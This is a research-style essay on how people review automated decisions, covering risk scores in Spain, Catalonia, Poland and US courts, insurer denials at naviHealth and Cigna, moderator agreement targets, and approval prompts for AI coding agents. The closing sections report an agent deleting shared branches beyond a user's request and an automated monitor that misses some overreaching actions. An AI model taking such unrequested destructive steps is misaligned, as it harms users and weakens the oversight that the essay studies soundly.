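Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate how likely a man who has abused his partner or former partner is to do so again. When a woman reports violence, a police officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions about the attack, the man and her situation. The software then rates the risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Police protection starts at the medium level, according to elDiario.es' *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (2022). Below that, women mainly get follow-up calls.

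Officers could raise the risk level VioGén assigned but not lower it. The 95% acceptance rate mentioned in section 1 comes from a 2014 study cited in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms. Officials later gave The New York Times a similar figure for an investigation that The Star republished.

The one-way rule protects women from officers who underestimate their danger, but it also makes the 95% harder to interpret. Officers who thought a score was too high had to leave it unchanged, and these cases were recorded as acceptance. Officers therefore rarely acted on a belief that a woman was in more danger than her score implied, but the 95% doesn't show how often they agreed with the score.

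So few changes could not have reached every woman who was later harmed. According to the ministry, about 8% of women at the negligible level and 14% of those at the low level later reported further harm. If officers had raised 50 in every 1,000 ratings at each level, and chosen only women who would otherwise have come to harm, they would still have missed 30 of the 80 at the negligible level and 90 of the 140 at the low level. But not all of those ratings were mistakes. A woman with a one-in-seven chance of further violence may really be at lower risk than most, and an attack on her doesn't prove that the rating was wrong. This makes the share of mistakes a reviewer catches much harder to measure for risk scores than for benefit claims, which usually have a right answer.

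The most serious evidence against VioGén comes from the Times's analysis of reports by a Spanish judicial agency, which gave the scores of 98 women whose current or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. One woman with a low rating, Lobna Hemid, told police near Madrid in January 2022 that her husband regularly beat her. The police accepted the rating, and she went home that night without further protection. A few days later she won a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. He killed her seven weeks after her report.

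The ministry objects that homicide victims' scores give a misleading picture, because some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and others involved a different partner. The count also needs a comparison. About 83% of active cases were at the two lowest levels when the Times investigated, but only 56% of the 98 victims were. If that 83% held throughout the period, women at the medium level or above were nearly four times as likely to die as those below it, so the score did carry information about danger. Even so, most of the victims were in the group that received little protection, and the count doesn't show whether any officer had doubted their scores. (Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, gives the figure as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of women killed since 2007 after any VioGén assessment, and the ministry has not disclosed all their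 scores.)

The ministry also rejected the Eticas audit, telling elDiario.es that it lacked academic rigour because it relied on 31 interviews with women, when police had carried out more than five million assessments. That is a fair objection to generalising from the interviews, in which 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. It doesn't affect the 95% figure or the one-way rule, since neither came from the interviews. The ministry had refused Eticas access to its data, which ruled out a larger study.

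A team at the University of Valencia obtained some of that data and took a more favourable view. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, finds the ministry's claim that VioGén reduces repeat violence consistent with the available evidence, but warns that homicides are too rare to predict well. The team also found a pattern that attentive reviewers might have been expected to correct. Relative to their numbers in the population, women born abroad were 1.9 times as likely as women born in Spain to have an active case at the medium level or above, but 5.2 times as likely to be killed after reporting violence. The second ratio is based on only 84 deaths, and may be due to courts or other services rather than the score. In the ministry's own sample, by contrast, foreign women had less recorded repeat violence, although the researchers suspect that these women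 are less likely to report a second attack.

In January 2025 the government announced an overhaul, VioGén 2. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the new version can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, police must enter more information about her, and some victims will get personalised protection plans. Officials called this a long-planned update. Sanz Gallardo presents it as a response to the system's failures and expects it to give officers more room for judgement. The extra questions may alert officers to facts that the old form left out, but they also make the assessment longer. In some places one officer was already responsible for more than 100 victims.

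### Prison staff in Catalonia

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, break the terms of temporary leave, or harm themselves or others. Staff interview the inmate and enter their findings, and the program returns a low, medium or high risk. About 100 of its 750 daily users are validators, who decide whether that level fits the information their colleagues entered and are free to disagree with it. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that validators agree with the algorithm in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). This is an official's estimate from an interview, not a published count, so it is weaker evidence than the similar figure for VioGén.

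Figures from an official 2014 report give a rough idea of what so few changes could achieve. RisCanvi had rated 77% of the former inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. About 82% of the people with a medium or high rating did not reoffend. These figures imply that, of every 1,000 people, about 109 reoffended and another 383 did not reoffend despite a medium or high rating. If validators changed 50 of the 1,000 ratings and were right every time, at least 333 of those 383 people would have kept the higher rating. The calculation combines data from an early version of the tool with a later estimate of agreement, and a medium rating does not mean that someone is certain to reoffend. Still, it suggests that validators who changed so few ratings could not have done much to correct the tool's tendency to overestimate risk.

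The justice department told Ara that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 found RisCanvi's predictions robust and comparable to those of similar tools abroad. The Valencia team agrees that RisCanvi identifies low-risk inmates fairly well, but finds it much weaker at identifying high-risk ones. Martínez Garay thinks it is reasonable to ease an inmate's conditions because of a low rating, but not to make them harsher automatically because of a high one. An agreement rate that combines both kinds of rating can't show whether validators make this distinction.

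### Polish job counsellors

The lowest override rate comes from the Polish system for sorting job seekers described in section 1. Its third category, or profile, contained about 30% of unemployed people and gave them access to hardly any support. Counsellors changed the computer's choice in 0.58% of cases, according to a labour ministry document cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had done so at least once, so many knew that they could change it.

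According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the ministry wanted the tool to advise staff, who kept the final say, but also to make decisions more uniform across the country. These aims conflicted, like the mandates described in section 2, and the software's design favoured uniformity. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a green on-screen warning that the system recorded every change. Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and in December of that year the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes.

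In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. Counsellors in many offices evidently approved results from a tool they did not believe in. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, cannot explain that. They may instead have lacked time or feared their supervisors, the two reasons AlgorithmWatch reports.

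The 0.58% figure also leaves out much of the counsellors' influence. They asked the unemployed person open questions, then chose answers from a fixed list that the person could not see. The list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness, so one counsellor would enter "too much competition" for a homeless person who seemed only to lack an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" for one with poor hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. Counsellors thus exercised discretion before the computer produced a result, and override statistics would not record it. Spanish officers and Catalan prison staff also interpret people's answers before entering them, so their override rates may also understate human influence.

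This hidden discretion did not make the system fairer. Unemployed people could not correct the counsellor's choice of answers or appeal against their profile. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

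### American judges

Judges in the United States depart from risk scores far more often. Many courts give them a score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. One of the best-known tools, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine factors such as age and criminal record. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on such tools, including the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the PSA's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their decisions were no more accurate than those of judges who did not receive it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they released people who went on to offend, or were strict with people who did not.

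A judge who never saw the recommendation would often have made the same decision, so the 70% does not measure the tool's influence. Measuring that requires comparing the two groups, and the comparison showed little influence, though it could have missed a modest effect. With two equal groups and an outcome that occurs in about 30% of cases, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

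A further analysis of the trial found that the PSA's recommendations would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did, so the null result does not mean that the judges were ignoring good advice. Overrides may do more damage when the tool is better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a machine-learning algorithm on past bail cases and found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, following the algorithm could have reduced crime (mostly failures to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%.

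Whether a particular override was right is hard to tell, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, dealt with this by using the random assignment of bail cases to judges who differed in leniency. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. These judges resemble Reviewer B in section 1. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, but they number only about six, since the study covered 62 judges.

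Judges may also have reasons to depart from a score they consider accurate. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a score for the risk of reoffending. The scores influenced sentences at first, but judges appeared to use them less over time, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were consistently lenient towards young defendants, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. A judge who regards young people as less blameworthy can accept that a defendant is high-risk and still impose a short sentence. Other departures are harder to justify, since Black defendants received longer sentences than the recommendations implied.

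Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should calm fears of automation bias in the courts. That seems reasonable for the American judges in these studies, but the studies offer little evidence about police officers or job counsellors. Judges also provide no safeguard if they override good advice at random.

### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

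The best evidence that reviewers can recognise a system's errors in ordinary work comes from a technical fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use the tool to help decide whether the county should investigate. It uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20 for each case. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low.

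A fault had caused the system to show staff some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with what staff decided. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even in cases where an override needed a supervisor's approval, which shows that they were not automatically approving what the system recommended.

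Staff still let some wrong scores through. A score counted as wrong here if it differed from what the tool would normally have calculated, whether or not it was right about the child. Staff may have found these errors relatively easy to notice because the score on the screen would not match the family's record. An error in the tool's normal formula would not create that mismatch.

### What separates the two groups?

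The records differ in several ways at once, which makes it difficult to isolate a cause.

| Tool and reviewer | Outputs changed | Changes allowed | What the reviewer had besides the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, police | about 5% | upwards only | an interview with the woman |
| RisCanvi, prison validators | 5% or less | any | colleagues' findings about the inmate |
| Polish profiling, job counsellors | 0.58% | any, with a written reason | an interview with the unemployed person |
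| PSA trial, judges | about 30% | any | the case and the arguments in court |
| Allegheny tool, call staff | more when the score was wrong | any, some with a supervisor's approval | the caller's allegation and the family's records |

Professional independence is the most obvious possible explanation. A judge is supposed to reach a personal decision and doesn't report to whoever bought the software, while a police officer or job counsellor works in a hierarchy that has adopted it. Spain allows a partial comparison because its police and judges can see the same VioGén score. The Valencia team's interviews suggest that judges give it only limited weight. But some judges do rely on it. In 2016 one refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Judges and police also use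 the score for different purposes. Sending a patrol past a woman's home barely affects the man's rights, but a restraining order restricts them, so a judge has reason to demand more evidence. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of independence from that of the type of decision.

Independent judges may also have their own shortcuts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In another, a simple two-factor rule best accounted for most participants' bail decisions. Some judges may therefore ignore a risk score because they already have a routine of the sort Lipsky described.

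Workload could explain the low rates in Spain and Poland, where officers and counsellors were clearly short of time. Eticas cites an observation that Spanish police relied more on the score when the pandemic increased their work, but it had no data to examine the effect. American judges can be just as hurried, yet they often depart from the scores. Perhaps people with heavy workloads use whatever shortcut is already established, which for a police officer is the score and for a judge may be following the prosecutor. None of these records compares the same reviewers in busy and quiet periods, so the idea remains untested.

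Angelova and colleagues collected details from case reports that the algorithm did not use, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant lived in another state. Adding these details made it easier to predict the decisions of judges who outperformed the algorithm, but harder to predict those of judges who did worse. The better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, while the worse ones were more likely to jail people from out of state, although living out of state is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. This suggests that judges override well when they choose the right extra facts. It doesn't explain why some groups override more than others, since Spanish officers had also spoken to the woman and still rarely changed her score.

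In the emissions study described in section 3, an experiment with online workers rather than public officials, people made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right figure. Poland's written justifications fit that result, but Allegheny shows that an extra step need not stop people from overriding when they have a good reason. It may matter more whether the system's output takes effect when the reviewer does nothing. The Polish profile and the VioGén level took effect unless someone changed them, whereas an American judge has to make a bail decision anyway and receives the score as advice, so strictly speaking the judge is not giving a sign-off. Raising a VioGén score can also create work for others, because a move from low to medium entitles the woman to police protection. Eticas notes that the system's designers set the thresholds between levels partly according to the resources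 available, so officers who raised many scores would soon have exceeded what their stations could provide.

Fear of blame is the explanation with the least field evidence. Polish counsellors reportedly feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change, and the Spanish researcher Ujué Agudo told the Times that the system gets credit for successes while people get blamed for failures. If reviewers see it that way, following the score also carries some risk for them. Accountability did reduce errors in the flight-simulator experiment in section 3, but the students there had no supervisor to fear. In Spain, Escarraman's family sued over the failure to assess her risk properly and protect her, and the 2020 verdict was against the state.

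## What happens when companies set speed or conformity targets for reviewers?

The Polish and Spanish records contain little about what supervisors demanded, so they don't show how much that pressure matters. In American health insurance, reporters have obtained documents that describe such demands. Under insurers' plan documents and the law, a clinician is supposed to consider each patient individually, but managers measure how fast reviewers work or how closely they follow a prediction.

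### naviHealth's 1% target

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It covers a nursing home stay after hospital if the patient needs skilled care every day. In 1987 a federal judge ruled in *Fox v. Bowen* that such patients have a right to an assessment of their own circumstances. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these stays for UnitedHealth's plans and other insurers. Its software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with six million earlier ones and estimates how many days the patient will stay.

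Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated naviHealth in 2023, in a series reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Internal documents showed that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. Under the 1% target, if the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days between them. Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing this and other goals, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload.

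UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave staff incentives to do so. naviHealth said the 1% target was one of several measures, and that it did not apply the target to individual patients or judge employees on it alone. In a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group added that case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, can approve further coverage but cannot deny it. The company said that only its medical directors, who are physicians, can deny coverage, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. It said coordinators use the tool to help choose when to review each patient.

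This reply concerns who signs the denials, but the target could still influence the coordinator, who decides whether a case goes to a physician at all. Suppose a coordinator has 27 patients, as one did when STAT visited, with an average predicted stay of 17 days. Their predicted stays total 459 days, so a 1% margin is less than five days for the whole group, compared with nearly 14 when the margin was 3%. Suppose one of them, recovering from knee surgery, still can't climb the stairs at home on day 17. Lynch described a similar patient and said Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay, so the claim for more days is doubtful.

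The coordinator thinks five more days are probably justified, but approving them would put the whole group over the limit unless another patient goes home early. If the coordinator refers the case and the physician refuses, the stay ends on time and the physician is responsible for the denial. The patient may appeal, but appeals add days too, and Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many. The coordinator therefore has a reason to refer the case even while believing the patient should stay. Under the target, a patient who leaves too soon also counts in the coordinator's favour.

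In 2021, staff complained that physicians, who could correct the result, were instead overruling staff recommendations for longer stays, in two cases for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

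### Biased towards the machine, or following orders?

Unlike a reviewer with automation bias, a reviewer who is following orders may act on a prediction even when convinced it is wrong. Their approvals would look the same in a log.

Most of the case managers who spoke to STAT were following orders. They had asked for longer stays, and said the company refused most of these requests. There were few of them, and people who complain to a reporter may not be typical. But several also said the algorithm was useful and the problem was how managers applied it.

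The physicians are harder to classify. In 2019, a naviHealth medical director argued that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for coverage. The director cited a predicted stay of 16.6 days, but Walter's medical notes showed that she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called her insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The director may have believed the prediction or merely found it a convenient reason. Either way, the case fits poorly with UnitedHealth's account of how medical directors work, although it involved another insurer's plan and happened before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth.

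Removing the pressure can help show whether reviewers were following orders or agreeing with the tool for other reasons. If they start departing from the tool at once, they had probably been following orders. Otherwise, they may trust the tool or may have stopped checking its output. naviHealth came close to running this test in November 2023, when it withdrew separate rules that had stopped frontline staff from approving certain requests, including most of those from permanent nursing-home residents. Staff had to send these requests to a physician, who almost always refused them, according to one current and one former employee. naviHealth disputed that but also said it did not know its denial rates, so nobody can tell what effect the change had.

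These problems need different remedies. Training people to recognise automation bias would not help a coordinator who already disagrees with the prediction, and dropping the target would not help a physician who believes the prediction.

### What the appeals show

The 90% error rate often quoted for nH Predict comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth and refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That means that of every 1,000 denials, about two were appealed and 1.8 were reversed. Nobody has checked the other 998, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 100%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high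 for denials in general.

Reversal rates are high outside naviHealth too. Federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed nursing-home denials ended in approval, compared with 97% when naviHealth had handled the request.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites better evidence of a change, from a Senate investigation. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, more than doubled its denial rate for care after a hospital stay once it began using the contractor naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. But the contractor and software were introduced together, and the targets that STAT documented date from 2022 and 2023, so it's unclear from the increase how much the contractor, the software or the targets each contributed.

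### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Reviewers at the insurer Cigna were reportedly under pressure to work fast. Its PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that fail this check go to a medical director for denial. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing former employees, that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Company documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

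Every month the directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica does not report a quota or a penalty, so the evidence of pressure is weaker than at naviHealth.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. A former Cigna executive, Ron Howrigon, replied that the company had been paying these claims before. In court, Cigna has called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an algorithm.

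One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, had bone pain, his doctor suspected a deficiency, and the test confirmed it. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting a batch of 50 claims took ten seconds. A director who spent ten minutes opening and reading a file like van Terheyden's would lose enough time to clear 500 claims at the average pace, and the lower total would appear on the scorecard.

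A Cigna director working at this speed has no time to develop doubts about a claim, whereas naviHealth's target affected people who had read the file and did have doubts. A regulator who inspected review times would therefore notice the problem at Cigna but could easily miss the one at naviHealth.

Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test necessary, seven months after it was done. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

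The cost of review helps explain why nobody read the files. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would turn down 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Former executives said that having a nurse and a doctor process a denial, as was usual, could cost a few hundred dollars. On those figures, denying the nerve test would save money only if nobody reviewed the claims properly.

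Alan Muney, the doctor whose team designed the system, defended it by saying that it picked out claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that manual review would require many more doctors and make medicine more expensive. If the list is accurate, that is a reasonable case for an automatic rule that the insurer applies openly, but not for having a doctor sign a letter saying that a test was medically unnecessary.

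### The lawsuits

Patients have sued both companies, largely over what their plans promised. In the UnitedHealth case, filed in November 2023, the judge dismissed several claims in 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

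UnitedHealth then argued that it should not have to produce coordinators' performance measures because coordinators cannot deny coverage. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected that argument and ordered the company to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors back to November 2017, and on whether the company had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The ruling concerned evidence and did not decide whether UnitedHealth had done anything wrong. According to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), a judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer in September and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts.

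The Cigna case began in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that its plans gave it the discretion to use an algorithm. In March 2025 the court disagreed because the plans required a "medical director" to determine medical necessity, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss Challenge*. The judge dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs whose cases, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx. Courthouse News notes that a ruling at this stage does not decide the merits. On October 30, 2026, the remaining plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of three million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

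### Laws that require a doctor to decide

Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's law, which requires them to be objective and flexible.

Arizona has since passed a more specific law, House Bill 2175, which took effect on July 1, 2026. Before an insurer denies a claim or a request for advance approval on grounds of medical necessity, a medical director must review the denial individually. According to the Arizona House of Representatives, the director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The bill's sponsor, Julie Willoughby, told Fox News that it ensures "a doctor, not a computer, is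 making medical decisions". An earlier draft would have barred insurers from using AI to deny claims on medical grounds, but the official summary of the final version does not mention AI.

A regulator can check parts of this. System logs can show which doctor signed a denial, whether that doctor opened the file and for how long, and a batch of 50 denials in ten seconds would be hard to pass off as individual review. Independent judgement is much harder to verify, because a longer review time doesn't show what the director did with it (section 1), and the word "solely" allows the recommendation to count for a great deal. By its own account, naviHealth already had a physician decide every denial, so a rule like Arizona's might have changed little there. (The law covers commercial insurance, while federal rules govern Medicare Advantage.)

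Such a law may do more by making denials expensive than by improving review. At ten minutes each, 300,000 denials would take 50,000 hours of doctors' time instead of 100, so an insurer might well decide to pay most of the smaller claims. Patients would then get their money even if doctors reviewed claims no better than before. The insurer would also pay for some unnecessary tests, and premiums would have to cover them.

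In March 2026, Arizona legislators were also considering SB 1628, a bill that would make insurers report data on their denials, according to the Arizona Medical Association's *Arizona Legislature Advances Insurance Reforms on Prior Authorization and Claims Denials* (2026). Such data could show a sudden rise in denials after an insurer adopts a new tool, but not how many were wrong.

### Agreement scores for labellers and moderators

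Companies that employ people to label training data or moderate online posts can score them on how often their decisions match a reference answer, which may come from a senior colleague, a majority of other workers or an AI system. The score catches inattentive workers on clear cases, as a seeded test case would, but on hard cases it can penalise workers for using their own judgement.

Suppose two moderators each handle 1,000 posts, of which 900 are clear and 100 are ambiguous. Careful people split 60 to 40 in favour of removing each ambiguous post, and the reference answers come from one of these people. The first moderator in the table judges every post independently. The second has noticed that the reference answer for ambiguous posts is usually "remove", so always removes them.

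| Moderator | Matches on 900 clear posts | Matches on 100 hard posts | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each post | 891 | about 52 | 94.3% |
| Predicts the reference answer | 891 | about 60 | 95.1% |

The first moderator matches the reference answer on only 52 hard posts because two careful people would both remove a post 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both keep it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). With a target of 95%, the company would reward the second moderator and warn the first. Once enough workers learn to predict the reference answer, the records show near-unanimous decisions to remove posts that 40% of careful people would have kept. A model trained on those labels would learn to treat the posts as clear violations. If the reference answers come from an AI system, the score rewards moderators for predicting that system's answers, even when their job is to correct them.

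Companies have a legitimate reason to want reviewers to agree, because users expect the same rules to apply to everyone. If senior staff write the reference answers after long discussion, a reviewer who learns to predict those answers may be learning the policy. Agreement targets are much harder to defend when the reference answer is one colleague's quick decision, or when the company sought human judgement because it had no settled answer.

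## How closely do people check the actions of AI agents before approving them?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that programmers who use AI agents seldom look closely at individual actions before approving them, even though they have more reason to look than most reviewers. The insurers' reviewers had targets to meet and were deciding about strangers, whereas programmers are often checking work they requested themselves, and a careless approval can destroy their own files.

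An AI agent carries out a task in a series of steps, using software tools. A coding agent, for example, edits a project's files and runs commands on a computer. In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops before such a step and shows a *permission prompt*, which displays the proposed action and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. This is a sign-off in the sense of section 1, but it happens far more often. The benefits officer signs once per claim, whereas one programming task can involve dozens of commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day, often in the middle of a project.

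Most of these commands are routine, such as running a test, but a few do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work within a project's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. To stop the command, a reviewer would have to read it, know what it does and notice that it goes further than the request.

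### One dangerous command among many

In the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

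Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect from approval fatigue. Part of the drop may also reflect which testers got that far, because those who approve without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

The 5% hit rate is so low that these testers may not have been reviewing at all. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts, and most of those prompts are probably for safe commands. A hit rate of 5% and a false override rate of up to about 3% are close to those of a rubber stamp (section 1), but the comparison is rough because the two rates come from different people.

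The testers in Anthropic's study probably could have recognised the danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. They missed a third of the threats overall, but only about 12% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete everything on the computer. The people and commands differed between the two studies, but the players caught about 88% of these destructive commands and the testers caught only 14% of theirs. That gap is so wide that the testers' main problem was probably attention, which fits research on rare targets (section 4).

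About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. A programmer who blocked one in five safe commands at work would get little use out of the agent.

### How far can the study be trusted?

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval prompts. On August 14, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In auto mode, a second AI model checks each potentially risky action against the user's instructions and a set of safety rules, then allows or blocks it. Anthropic gains if customers can leave its agents running for longer, so it had an interest in showing that human review is weak.

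The testers also had little to lose, since they were not working on their own projects and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer would probably be more careful with a command that would delete an employer's customer database. But the task was also easier than real review in some ways. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes look like sensible steps towards the goal. The true figure for working developers could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. Even if it were three times as high, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

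The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had refused six. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. This suggests that routine human approval adds very little protection once such a check is in place. People might do better if they saw only the few actions the check found doubtful, but the study did not test this.

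Evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. An AI model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

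The automated check did worse in another test, in March, when Anthropic ran it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so a person had caught those. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review such changes themselves. Its results support the claim that the check does better than people usually do with approval prompts, but they don't show that it does better than a person who reads each one.

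### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user's approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people check plans more closely.

The rates alone can't prove this, because plans may deserve rejection more often. A user might reject a safe plan because it leaves out a feature.

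Still, a plan is much easier to judge than a command. The user sees it before the work begins, it is written in ordinary language, and it deals with what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone. Rejecting it takes a sentence or two of explanation and may produce a better result. A command comes up for approval in the middle of the work and looks much like the 20 before it. Refusing it delays the task, and the user gains nothing if the command was harmless.

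Users' settings also suggest that many see prompts as an interruption. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts off.

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned to watch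 for trouble and step in, which could be a better use of their attention than approving every step. They may also have been giving the agent harder tasks. However, an interruption comes too late if the agent has already permanently deleted something.

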